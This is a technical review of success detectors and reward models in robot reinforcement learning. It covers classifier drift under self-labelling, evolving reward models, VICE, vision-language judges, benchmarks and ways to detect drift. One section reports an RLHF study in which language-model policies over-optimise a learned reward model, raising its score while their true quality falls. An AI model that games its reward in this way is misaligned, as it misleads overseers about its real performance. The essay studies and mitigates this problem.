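| −3.5 | 42 | 0% | 0% | Undecided | Reject |
| +8.2 | 35 | 0% | 3% | Undecided | Accept |

The refreshed classifier accepted more failures than the frozen one in five of the seven rounds. The frozen classifier accepted a true gain or rejected a true loss in six of the seven rounds. The refreshed classifier did so in one, and in that round it accepted nearly half of the new policy's failures.

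None of this changed which policies went into service, because an undecided test also led to a rollback. In the two rounds where one version would have kept a policy that the other would not, the sealed evaluation made the decision. In the two rounds with 100% acceptance, however, the refreshed classifier flagged almost no failures in either the old or the new policy, so it showed no difference between them. A team that kept every new policy unless the test showed a loss would have put the worse policy into service in both rounds.

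In 98 of the 114 rounds, the two classifiers differed on at most one of the 300 episodes collected for training, and they never differed on more than 12. On the next policy's evaluation episodes, they differed on as many as 68 of 300. A team that checked the refresh only on its training episodes would have seen almost no change.

The replay can't show exactly which policies a frozen classifier would have produced, because the refreshed classifier chose the training episodes in the original runs. But the two classifiers would have chosen nearly the same episodes, so the policies would probably have been similar.

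### A refresh without failures

The two rounds with 100% acceptance came after rounds in which the collected episodes contained no failures. A classifier usually learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $p(x_i)$ is the classifier's estimated probability of success. If every $y_i$ is 1, the second term vanishes, and the network can reduce the loss to almost zero by answering "success" to everything. Training no longer gives it any reason to preserve what it knew about failures.

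Huang and colleagues found this in three rounds of one run. In one of these rounds, the frozen copy rejected all 36 failures, so those failures were not hard to recognise, unlike the look-alikes at the basket's edge.

As the policy improves, a batch of attempts is more likely to contain no failures. If a policy succeeds 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, there is a 5% chance that 300 attempts contain no failures. At 99.5% success, the chance is 22%. For a batch of 50 attempts, it is 36% even at 98% success. Training the detector on its own labels adds another risk, because if it wrongly accepts the few failures in a batch, the labels will show no failures at all.

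Failure-free batches don't explain all the damage. In the first two rounds in the table, the refreshed classifier accepted about half of the failures, while the frozen one accepted at most a tenth. These rounds came from a different task than the failure-free run, and it isn't clear why the refreshed classifier did worse in them.

### Own labels and true labels in the driving loop

The driving experiments compared two ways of updating the critic. In each round, the policy proposed 20 trajectories for each of 20,000 traffic scenes, and the critic picked the one it rated best. Under the own-label rule, Huang and colleagues trained the critic further to prefer its pick over the other 19 proposals. Under the true-label rule, they obtained the correct driving scores for the proposals in 2,000 of the scenes and refitted the critic on all the true labels gathered so far.

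After the first round, the reported gain exceeded the gain in the unseen city by 0.095 with the own-label critic and by 0.045 with the true-label critic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The own-label critic kept one new policy in each of its three runs, and all three were worse than the policies they replaced. The true-label critic kept none of its 15 candidates, which was correct because the sealed evaluation confirmed no improvement in any of the main driving runs.

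This favours true labels, but a critic that rejected everything would have had the same perfect record. Both refreshed critics also tended to underestimate gains after the first round.

True labels from the three training cities didn't make the critic reliable everywhere. In the runs that started from a published policy, the critic's rank correlation with the true scores in Boston was 0.48 before the loop and fell to between 0.13 and 0.44 after refreshing. A fleet that adds a site would face the same problem if all its outside labels came from the old sites.

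### Some scores go out of date by definition

Judging whether a can has ended up in the basket doesn't depend on the policy, but forecasting success halfway through the episode does, because the same position may lead to success with one policy and failure with another.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, built a reward model that makes such forecasts. Its target is

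$$r_t = P_\pi(\text{success} \mid o_0,\dots,o_t),$$

the probability that policy $\pi$ will complete the task, given everything observed up to step $t$. Suppose the first policy completes 40% of insertions once the peg is at the mouth of the socket, and a later policy completes 90%. A score of 0.4 at that point was correct for the first policy and is far too low for the later one, although the image is the same and nobody has mislabelled anything.

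The model's training target for the last step of an episode is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The target for each earlier step is the forecast for the next step, made by a slowly updated copy of the network. Repeated training carries the final outcome back to the earlier steps. Although the model learns partly from its own forecasts, each chain of forecasts ends in an outcome label, so new outcomes can correct it.

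This is a reason to update forecasting models that doesn't apply to detectors of finished states. A forecasting model needs new outcome labels even if the cameras are perfect and the policy doesn't fail in any new ways.

### An evolving reward model on a physical arm

Wu and colleagues also tested RL with Evolving Rewards (RLER), which updates the reward model as the policy changes. In one task, the robot had to pick up a carrot from a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. In the other, it had to place one shuttlecock onto another.

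The researchers recorded 50 episodes with the starting policy and used them to train the reward model and then the policy. They recorded another 50 with the improved policy and updated both models again. For comparison, they trained a reward model once on all 100 episodes, kept it fixed, and used it to train the starting policy. Both arrangements used the same amount of data and training. The table gives successes out of total trials.

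| Task and conditions | Starting policy | RLER, round 1 | RLER, round 2 | Fixed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot, familiar | 24/25 | 25/25 | 25/25 | 24/25 |
| Carrot, unfamiliar | 8/25 | 10/25 | 17/25 | 12/25 |
| Shuttlecock, familiar | 21/30 | 26/30 | 27/30 | 26/30 |
| Shuttlecock, unfamiliar | 9/20 | 12/20 | 16/20 | 13/20 |

In unfamiliar conditions, where objects had different positions, rotations or colours, RLER's success rate was 20 percentage points higher on the carrot task and 15 points higher on the shuttlecock task, a total of eight more successes in 45 trials. If the two methods were equally good and the trials independent, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight. Four of the five extra carrot successes came from one condition, in which the carrot was near the limit of the arm's reach.

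Half of the fixed reward model's training data came from the improved policy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reward model never sees the new policy's behaviour. RLER also trained the policy in two stages, while the fixed arrangement trained it in one. Training the policy in two stages with a reward model frozen after the first would separate the effect of staged training from that of updating the reward model.

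Wu and colleagues report the policies' success rates, but not how the reward model's error rates changed. In describing the physical experiments, they don't say who or what judged the outcomes. The general training recipe gives partial credit to failed episodes that resemble successful ones. This may help a policy learn from near misses, but if a team also used the reward model as a success detector, it could make the model more lenient towards failures that look like successes.

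### Keeping the verified outcome separate

*FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combines a refreshed evaluator with independently verified outcomes. The evaluator estimates the robot's progress and the risk of eventual failure. Each round, the researchers refresh it with new episodes, freeze a copy, and use that copy to score all stored episodes before they update the policy, so the scores in one update come from a single version. They treat the risk estimates as provisional once the policy has changed, because the estimates describe what would happen if the previous policy continued.

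The final reward for success or failure comes from the verified outcome, not from the evaluator. Progress enters the reward as a difference between successive estimates, with the estimate at the end of the episode set to zero. Over a whole episode, the discounted differences add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0), \qquad \Phi(s_T)=0,$$

where $\Phi$ is estimated progress. The total depends only on the starting state, so a robot can't earn more by reaching a look-alike that the progress model overrates. In *Robo-Dopamine*, by contrast, the progress model itself decides when the task is complete. The risk penalty in FIERCE has no such protection, and errors in it can still change what the policy learns.

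FIERCE's comparison with a frozen Robometer is only weak evidence for refreshing the evaluator, because the two systems also differ in their networks and their use of failure risk, and each system had only one training run per task. FIERCE's main control experiment removes the risk penalty but keeps the refreshed evaluator, so it doesn't test the effect of refreshing.

### A better detector may not rescue the policy

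Language models provide the clearest evidence of what several rounds of retraining on outside labels can do. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. They replaced the people with a 7-billion-parameter model so they could measure true performance exactly. The reward models that trained the policy had 70 or 160 million parameters.

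In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers retrained the small reward model on these choices and then trained the policy against it. They looked for over-optimisation, where the policy's score on the small reward model keeps rising while its true performance falls.

Over-optimisation declined from round to round but never disappeared. True performance collapsed under the first reward model once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but stayed well above that level over the same distance under later ones. Most methods gained little after the third round.

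Part of the improvement came from more data, since the reward models trained on all the labels collected so far did best. But models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, so fresh labels helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

Results also depended on which version of the policy each round started from. The most reliable method restarted from the original policy each round and trained it against the newest reward model. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised early and did not recover, even though the reward model kept receiving new labels. They attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which left later training with few different answers to learn from. Starting partway between the old and new policies worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

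This suggests that correcting a robot fleet's detector may not be enough if the policy has already practised a look-alike for several rounds. Restarting the policy each round, as the RECAP team did, may avoid this, but it loses anything the policy learned that isn't in the stored data. It is uncertain how far the result applies to robots, because Wolf and colleagues studied comparisons between written answers and had labels that were correct by definition.

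### Training the detector against the policy

The best-known adversarial method for training success classifiers is VICE (variational inverse control with events). *SERL* includes it as an alternative to a classifier trained on hand-picked successes and failures.

1. A person supplies images of the finished task.
2. The robot practises, and the program adds every state it visits to the classifier's training set, labelled as a failure.
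3. The classifier learns to tell the person's images from the visited states.
4. The policy trains on the logarithm of the classifier's success probability.
5. The cycle repeats with the new policy.

This makes it hard for a policy to exploit a mistake for long. If the policy finds a pose that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, it returns to that pose often, and each visit adds another example labelled as a failure. The pose's score falls until the policy no longer favors it. Nobody has to predict the mistake or collect failures in advance.

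But the visited states also include real successes. Suppose the classifier sees equal numbers of success examples and visited states. If $p_E(x)$ is the share of the examples that look like $x$ and $p_\pi(x)$ the share of the visited states that do, the best possible classifier outputs

$$D(x) = \frac{p_E(x)}{p_E(x)+p_\pi(x)}.$$

In a simplified case, the classifier judges only final images, and all the person's examples show an upright can in the basket. The policy leaves the can upright in 60% of attempts and on its side in the basket in another 10%. Upright cans score 1/1.6, or 0.63. Cans on their side score zero because they appear only among the states labelled as failures, even though they are real successes. If the policy later leaves the can upright every time, the score for upright cans drops to 0.5. The output therefore isn't a stable probability of success, and a fleet can't use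 a fixed threshold on it to count successes.

The full method reduces this problem with a different formula,

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward is $f$ rather than $D$. In theory, $f$ settles at the logarithm of the true success probability. That can't protect a kind of success that is missing from the person's examples, though, because the classifier has only ever seen it labelled as a failure.

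### A few human answers

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) added human labels to VICE and called the result VICE-RAQ, after "reinforcement learning with active queries". At fixed intervals, their program finds the state with the highest success score since the last query and asks a person whether it is a success. If the person says yes, the state joins the success examples. Otherwise nothing changes, because the state already counts as a failure.

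Asking a person to label the states the classifier scored highest worked better than asking about the states it was least sure of. The policy is trained to reach high-scoring states, so wrongly accepting one of them does the most harm. However, the person may never be asked about a real success that the classifier scored low.

A few answers can change the detector's scores a lot. Suppose the person in the can example supplied 80 images of upright cans and later confirms that one can on its side is also a success. That image is one of 81 success examples, and cans on their side make up 10% of the visited states, so their score rises from zero to 0.11. After ten such answers, their score is 0.53, not far below the 0.60 that upright cans now get.

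Singh and colleagues compared four methods on a physical arm, with 80 success images per task. RAQ uses the human answers but not VICE's automatic failure labels, and the fixed classifier uses neither. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Queries | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
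| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The person answered questions about fewer than one in 200 of the robot's time steps. Each entry is based on ten trials, so small differences would mean little, but VICE-RAQ and the fixed classifier differ clearly on every task.

These robots learned each task within a few hours by trial and error, and such a policy tries many things that are absent from a fixed classifier's training data. A fleet usually starts with a policy that already works, so its frozen detector should encounter fewer unfamiliar behaviors. A fixed classifier can also do much better when trained on good examples of failure. Singh and colleagues point out that how much a policy exploits the classifier depends strongly on how well those examples cover what the policy might do.

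### Which arrangement fits which fleet

A frozen detector is a reasonable starting point for a fleet that filters episodes by their final state, provided the cameras show clearly whether the task is done. It gives the team a fixed reference, and in the basket loop it matched or beat the self-labelled version in nearly every round. It can't correct the errors it started with, so the team still needs some outside labels to find out whether a new policy triggers them.

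When checks find new errors or the fleet's surroundings change, it is best to retrain the detector on outside labels. In the candy-pushing experiment, a classifier updated with human confirmations stayed accurate after scene changes that made the frozen one useless. The case for retraining is even stronger for models that predict success midway through an episode, because they need new outcome data whenever the policy changes. RLER's results also support retraining but are too small to show how much a fleet would gain.

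Retraining the detector on its own labels has the weakest support of the options. It might help the detector adjust to a gradual change in appearance, but a team that tries it should keep confirmed failures in the training set and compare each new version with a frozen copy of the detector, using labels from an outside source.

Adversarial training suits a robot learning a new task by reinforcement learning when the team has pictures of success but few of failure, and someone can answer occasional questions. The team would still need a separate detector to report success rates, because the adversary's scores change with the policy even when the definition of success stays the same.

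## Can a general-purpose vision-language judge avoid the problem?

A general-purpose vision-language judge can avoid part of the problem. If nobody retrains it, it can't learn from the loop's wrong labels, so it escapes the damage that self-labelling did to the basket classifier. But it still mistakes some kinds of failure for success more often than others, so its error rate changes when a new policy fails in a different mix of ways.

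A small classifier is trained on images of one task, often showing few kinds of failure. A general-purpose vision-language model is trained on a much wider variety of images, so it may recognise a failure that the team never thought to record.

A frozen small classifier can't learn from wrong labels either, so the larger model protects better against drift only if its broad training makes it more accurate on unfamiliar failures.

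### Five off-the-shelf judges on the basket recordings

Huang and colleagues tested four vision-language models from the Qwen family and RoboReward-8B, the larger of the two reward models from *RoboReward*, on the evaluation episodes they had recorded in the basket loop. They showed each Qwen model nine frames from each of two cameras, asked in fixed wording whether the robot had completed the instruction, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. For RoboReward-8B, they used its usual progress score. They set a threshold for each judge on each task using episodes from the starting policy.

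They then repeated the keep-or-reject test using each judge's verdicts and compared the resulting decisions with those based on the simulator's success check for the same episodes. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Look-alikes accepted, of 196 | Failures accepted after the failure-free refresh, of 36 | Correct decisions, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
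| The loop's own classifier | 33% | 100% | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69% | 0% | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23% | 0% | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% | 0% | 27 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3% | 0% | 26 |
| RoboReward-8B | 42% | 0% | 24 |

All five judges rejected the 36 failures that the classifier accepted after retraining on a batch without failures. The frozen copy of the classifier rejected them too, so a team could have avoided these errors without a larger model.

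Only two of the five models did better than the classifier on the look-alike failures. Size seems to help, since the larger model accepted far fewer look-alikes in both Qwen generations. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted only 3%, which suggests the camera images contained enough information to recognise most of these failures.

Yet Qwen3-VL-32B reached the correct decision in only 26 of 38 rounds. Over all the recorded episodes, its false-positive rate was 0.08, slightly better than the classifier's 0.11, but its true-positive rate was 0.69, against 1.00 for the classifier. Rejecting so many successes makes a real improvement harder to see. If a judge has the same error rates for both policies, the gain it reports is

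$$\hat\Delta = (t-f)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gain. With these rates, a true gain of ten points appears as 8.9 points to the classifier and 6.1 points to Qwen3-VL-32B. If the results are equally noisy, detecting the smaller difference takes about twice as many episodes, and the test stopped at 300 pairs.

Qwen3-VL-32B, the stricter judge, wouldn't produce cleaner training data on average either. For a policy that succeeds in 66% of attempts, the overall rates imply a precision of about 0.94 with Qwen3-VL-32B and 0.95 with the classifier. Qwen3-VL-32B would do better in rounds with many look-alikes, but the team would lose almost a third of the successes in ordinary rounds.

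The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had trained it for these tasks and cameras, while the other judges received only a threshold. Its lead was also smaller in another set of 31 rounds, from runs in which decisions were based on the sealed evaluation: it made 25 correct decisions, and the best of the other judges made 23.

Computing time is probably not the main obstacle. Qwen3-VL-32B took 722 seconds to judge a thousand episodes, about twice as long as Qwen3-VL-8B. At that speed it could process a day's output from the MT-Opt fleet, around 23,000 episodes, in under five hours.

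### A vision-language model in charge of the loop

Huang and colleagues also ran the loop with Qwen2.5-VL-3B in place of the classifier, once for each of the three tasks. The model selected the training episodes, and its verdicts determined whether to keep each new policy. Over 15 rounds it kept three policies, all real improvements. It also rolled back two policies that the sealed evaluation confirmed were better.

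The vision-language judge's decisions matched those based on true success in 11 of the 15 rounds. A classifier frozen before the loop would have matched in 13. This is the fairest comparison between a general model and a small one because neither learned from the loop's labels, but a two-round difference is too small to rank them with confidence.

Most of the model's errors were tests that ended without a decision. In one round, the new policy's success rate was 44 points lower than the old one's. The test based on true success rejected the new policy after 29 pairs of episodes, while the test based on the model's verdicts had reached no decision after 300. The loop still went back to the old policy, as it did after every undecided test.

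The accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, differed widely between similar tasks. The researchers fitted one threshold on 510 episodes and tested it on 300 more. The true-positive rate exceeded the false-positive rate by 0.94 on one basket task and by 0.36 on another, although both used the same robot, cameras and basket. A ten-point gain in the robot's true success rate would therefore appear as 9.4 points on the first task and 3.6 on the second.

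### What the benchmarks show

The basket test used fairly small judges and three tasks. Benchmarks cover many more models, robots and tasks, but each model judges a fixed set of recordings.

FailBench is the broadest test of yes-or-no verdicts. Navasardyan and colleagues assembled 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them recorded on physical robots, and tested 13 detectors. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which means roughly one wrong verdict in four. Gemma-4-31B-it followed at 0.75.

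Accuracy depended strongly on what the judge had to see. The models usually detected when the robot had moved the wrong object, but they often missed a slipped grasp or a gripper that had closed on nothing. On a set of assembly tasks where success depends on close physical contact, no model scored above 0.60. As a robot practises, its failures may well shift from moving the wrong object to errors in grasping and contact, because it learns to find the right object before it learns to insert it properly.

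Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it. The reasoning often mentioned the doubtful point, but the model still answered "success", as if that were the default unless failure was proven. In one episode the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model described the apple as being in the bowl. The researchers read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol, so these examples illustrate the bias towards success but don't measure it. More reasoning is unlikely to fix this, since the model's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones.

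A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.78, slightly above the 0.76 of the best one alone, at about three times the cost. Cropping the images helped about as much. One model call located the part of the scene needed to judge the outcome, and a second judged the enlarged region. This raised Gemini 3 Flash from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 wrong verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. Cropping might help with cans held at the basket's edge, but nobody appears to have tried it on those recordings.

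### Does training on robot failures help?

FailBench includes five detectors made by fine-tuning a general model on examples of robot failure, and all five scored below the models they started from. Guardian came closest, scoring 0.627 against its base model's 0.629. It had an advantage on the two sources from its own developers' benchmark, and without those it scored 0.596 against 0.639.

Some published scores hid the problem. RoboFAC-7B had a reported accuracy of 80.6%, but 80% of the episodes in that test set were failures. On a balanced set of 60 episodes from the same source, it labelled 58 as failures, including 28 of the 30 successes. Its errors were the opposite of Gemma's, and it would leave a practising policy with almost no episodes to imitate.

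*RoboReward* supports the opposite conclusion. In its benchmark, each model rates the robot's progress from 1 to 5 in 2,831 human-checked episodes. RoboReward-8B ranked first of 22 models, with a mean error of 0.665 points. The error was 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.851 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. The table compares RoboReward-8B with its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in three sets of tests.

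| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | RoboReward-8B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboReward* benchmark, mean error in points | 0.892 | 0.665 | RoboReward-8B |
| FailBench, balanced accuracy | 0.675 | 0.619 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Basket look-alikes accepted | 34% | 42% | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Correct basket decisions, of 38 | 27 | 24 | Qwen3-VL-8B |

The disagreement may arise partly because rating a robot's progress differs from deciding whether it has completed a task. The failure examples used in training probably matter too. *RoboReward* made most of its examples from successful recordings, and training on these did little to help its smaller model judge failures that policies produced themselves. Without the manufactured failures, the model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on the whole benchmark, but barely changed on the part that came from real policy evaluations (0.806 with them, 0.797 without).

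Fine-tuning can work well when the test resembles the training data. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on a collection of robot failures and measured how well its scores ranked attempts by quality. The result rose from 0.44 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is encouraging for a fleet that can label its own failures, but it is not evidence that the tuned model will recognise the failures of a later policy.

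Without any such tuning, Robometer also did best at detecting failures in 100 episodes from a physical arm in unfamiliar scenes. Its average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the smaller RoboReward model and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. On the *RoboReward* benchmark, GPT-5 mini had beaten that same RoboReward model. The tests used the models differently, since Liang and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in the scores from frame to frame, but a team that chose its judge from one ranking could easily have chosen poorly for the other job.

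### Newer and larger models

Not all judges from the leading AI companies share the bias towards success found in FailBench. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a learned simulator for robots, tested GPT-5 on 50 successful and 50 failed clips from physical robots. The model accepted 10% of the failures and rejected 34% of the successes. These error rates are close to those of Qwen3-VL-32B in the basket test, and they would make a true gain of ten percentage points in success rate appear as 5.6. In *VISOR* (2026), a study of automatic robot testing, a GPT model likewise accepted few failures but missed many successes, while a Gemini model recognised more successes but also accepted more failures.

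More recent models still have trouble in cluttered scenes. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested judges including Gemini 3.1 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on videos of simulated robots trying to pick up partly hidden objects. The judges could not reliably classify each video as a success or one of four kinds of failure, which is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers had expected judging an attempt to be easier than controlling the robot.

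There is less published evidence on the newest models. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to control a humanoid robot. A person judged each outcome from video, separately from the model's own statement that it had finished. Those trials don't show how accurate the model would be as a detector. No published study appears to have tested a leading commercial model as the judge over several rounds of robot practice, so a current one might do considerably better than the Qwen models did.

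### From a benchmark score to the next policy's failures

Even a much better score would leave a problem, because a benchmark's false-positive rate depends on the mix of failures its designers chose. Navasardyan and colleagues drew evenly from the types of failure in each source so that the most common type would not dominate. This is sensible for comparing models, but a policy's failures are not evenly spread across types, and after a few rounds of retraining most of them may be of one type.

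In the tray experiment, the judge accepted none of the hovers above the rim but nearly all below it, so a test set with only one kind would be a poor measure of its accuracy on the other.

Benchmarks also tend to leave out the cases that matter most in later rounds. FailBench excludes attempts labeled suboptimal in one source, partial progress in another, and near completion in a third, where the label means that the robot did the right thing in the right place but missed one minor requirement. This avoids arguments over the correct label, but an improving policy probably produces more of these attempts, and a fleet's detector has to classify every one.

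Performance also varies widely between data sources, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Flash scored from 0.60 to 0.90 across the sources in FailBench. On the *RoboReward* benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro had a mean error of 0.37 points on one set of recordings and 1.49 on another. A judge's performance on a fleet's own tasks could fall anywhere in such a range, or outside it. Liang and colleagues note that teams often use reward models on failures far from the training data, including failures from a policy's exploration during reinforcement learning. A policy that trains on a judge's scores can also shift towards failures that the judge accepts, as the drawer experiments showed. Fixed recordings can't reproduce that shift.

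Some evidence suggests that offline accuracy does matter for training. *RoboReward* compared reward models of varying accuracy on three simulated tasks and found a correlation of 0.83 between their accuracy on held-out episodes and the success of policies trained with them. The held-out episodes came from the same tasks that the policies then practised, so the result is a good reason to test a judge on the fleet's own tasks, with outside labels, before relying on it. It is weaker support for choosing a judge by its average accuracy across other people's robots, and it doesn't show how long a judge that tests well will stay accurate once the policy changes.

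## How can a team notice drift before it spoils the next round?

The most reliable way to notice drift is to label a random sample of the new policy's episodes, by hand or with a dedicated sensor, before using the detector's verdicts for training. Comparing the labels with the verdicts shows which kinds of failure the detector now marks as successes, and how many. Most checks that take less work use the wrong episodes or produce numbers that improve as the detector gets worse.

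### What the usual checks miss

The reported success rate goes up when the detector accepts more failures. In the earlier example of drift, the reported rate rose almost three points while the policy's actual success rate fell ten.

Accuracy on validation episodes has a different weakness, because these episodes usually come from an earlier policy. *GroundedDream* (2026), which trains robot policies with the help of a learned simulator, is a typical example. For each physical task, the researchers recorded 80 episodes with the starting policy. They used 50 to train a success classifier, 15 to set its threshold and 15 to test it. Such a test can catch a bad classifier before the loop begins, but it includes no episodes from later policies.

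A team can also keep a fixed reference set of recordings with trusted labels, which the detector scores again each round. If the set contains failures, it can show that a refresh has damaged the detector, as with the basket classifier that was retrained on a batch without failures. It can't reveal a change in the policy, because the recordings stay the same and a frozen detector will normally give them the same verdicts every round.

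Guan and colleagues built a reference set of 348 final states, some successes and some staged failures, and photographed each from four angles. The judge used in the tray experiment accepted none of the failures in photographs from that experiment's camera angle, so under the researchers' rule it had no blind spot at that angle. Yet when the same judge selected training episodes in a practice loop, 81% of the failures it accepted were hovers. The reference set had no hovers below the tray's rim.

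### Fresh labels, sorted by kind of failure

To check a new policy, the team draws episodes at random, and a person labels each one a success or failure without seeing the detector's verdict. The person also notes what went wrong in each failure. Comparing these labels with the detector's verdicts gives each failure mode's share of all episodes, $p_m$, and the fraction of those failures that the detector accepts as successes, $a_m$. The product $p_m a_m$ is the share of all episodes that are accepted failures of that kind.

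Guan and colleagues recommend reporting the product, the acceptance rate, and the counts used to calculate them. As the grasping example showed, the product matters most for training data, and the acceptance rate matters most for retries.

Even with fresh labels, a detector can look accurate if the team doesn't break failures down by type. Luo and colleagues pooled episodes from before and after training on their second cabinet layout. Robometer's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.813 for successes against all failures, but 0.372 for successes against wrong-object failures. When a success was paired with a wrong-object failure, Robometer usually scored the failure higher.

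Recording side effects also helps. After Robometer training from the supervised starting policy, wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points, but episodes in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 15.7. The difference came from episodes in which it opened both drawers, which would count as ordinary successes under a yes-or-no label.

### Better policies leave fewer failures to check

Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time and a person labels 300 random episodes. About 30 will be failures. If the detector accepted 6 of them, the estimated false-positive rate is 0.20, but 30 cases don't pin it down well. The Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, is

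$$\frac{\hat f+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat f$ is the estimated rate, $n$ is the number of failures and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 0.10 to 0.37. The table shows how the interval widens as the policy improves.

| Success rate | Failures in 300 episodes | Accepted failures | 95% interval for the false-positive rate |
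|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 30 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
| 80% | 60 | 12 | 0.12 to 0.32 |
| 90% | 30 | 6 | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| 98% | 6 | 1 | 0.03 to 0.56 |

If the detector had accepted 3 of 30 failures in the previous round, the apparent doubling to 6 of 30 could easily be chance. Collecting 150 failures takes about 1,500 labelled episodes at a 90% success rate and 7,500 at 98%. Splitting failures by type leaves even fewer in each group.

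The interval also assumes that episodes are independent, but in the basket runs, repeated attempts from the same starting position nearly always ended the same way. The sample should therefore cover as many starting positions as possible.

A team that only filters training data has an easier job. The 6 accepted failures are 2% of the 300 episodes, with an interval of about 1% to 4%. This estimate is precise enough to show that few failures are entering the training set, even though the false-positive rate is still uncertain.

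A team can also get more failures by staging them. Guan and colleagues staged 320 hovers, far more than their improved policy produced in 10,000 attempts. Staged failures are especially useful when they come close to success, but they only test the detector on mistakes that someone has thought of, and they can't show how often the policy makes those mistakes.

### Labelling only the accepted episodes

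Teams may prefer to label only accepted episodes, since the policy will imitate them. A random sample of these lets a team estimate the detector's precision, but not how many successes it rejected.

Suppose a detector accepts 860 of 1,000 episodes, and labels on a sample of the accepted episodes suggest that 3% are failures, which makes about 834 successes and 26 failures. If all 140 rejected episodes failed, the true-positive rate is 1.00 and the false-positive rate is 26/166, or 0.16. If 100 of them were successes, the true-positive rate is 0.89 and the false-positive rate is 26/66, or 0.39. The accepted episodes look the same in both cases, so a team can't tell the cases apart by labeling only those episodes.

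The team can tell these cases apart by labeling a small random sample of the rejected episodes. In this example, 40 labeled episodes would include about 29 successes in the second case and none in the first. The team should sample the two groups separately and weight the results by the size of each group.

### Signals that need no labels

Labels are expensive, so it would be useful to detect drift from the detector's outputs or the robots' data alone. However, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled new data is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Any label-free method therefore relies on assumptions about how the data has changed.

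Their own method learns a confidence threshold from labelled old data, then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of examples above that threshold. It was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods in their tests, but it assumes the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. The frozen basket classifier was highly confident about the two cans held at the basket's edge, so this method would probably count both mistakes as correct verdicts.

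**Disagreement between detectors** can be a better signal. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built an alarm on it:

1. They train a classifier whose last layer is a probability distribution over possible layers, so they can draw many slightly different versions of it.
2. On held-out old data, they record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the average prediction. They repeat this on many random samples to learn what is normal.
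3. They compute the same number on new, unlabelled data and raise an alarm if it is unusually high.

But the versions share all their earlier layers, so if those layers don't capture the gap between the can and the basket floor, every version may give the same wrong answer. Separate models can also share a weakness, such as the bias towards success that Navasardyan and colleagues found in vision-language models, so several of them may accept the same look-alike.

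Comparing a refreshed detector with its frozen copy is a good way to notice drift caused by the refresh, and it needs no labels. In the basket loop, the two differed on at most one of the new policy's 300 evaluation episodes in 69 of 114 rounds, so a large difference stands out. But the comparison misses any look-alike that both copies accept.

A second detector is more useful if it uses different evidence from the first. Bedi trained detectors to find the failures among episodes that a script had marked as successes. A detector that used joint velocities caught 97% of the misplaced cubes and 65% of the badly seated pegs. One that used the final camera image caught 99% of the cubes and 94% of the pegs. The joint-velocity results are probably too high, because they depended on tiny differences that sensor noise on a physical robot would hide. Both detectors needed labelled failures for training.

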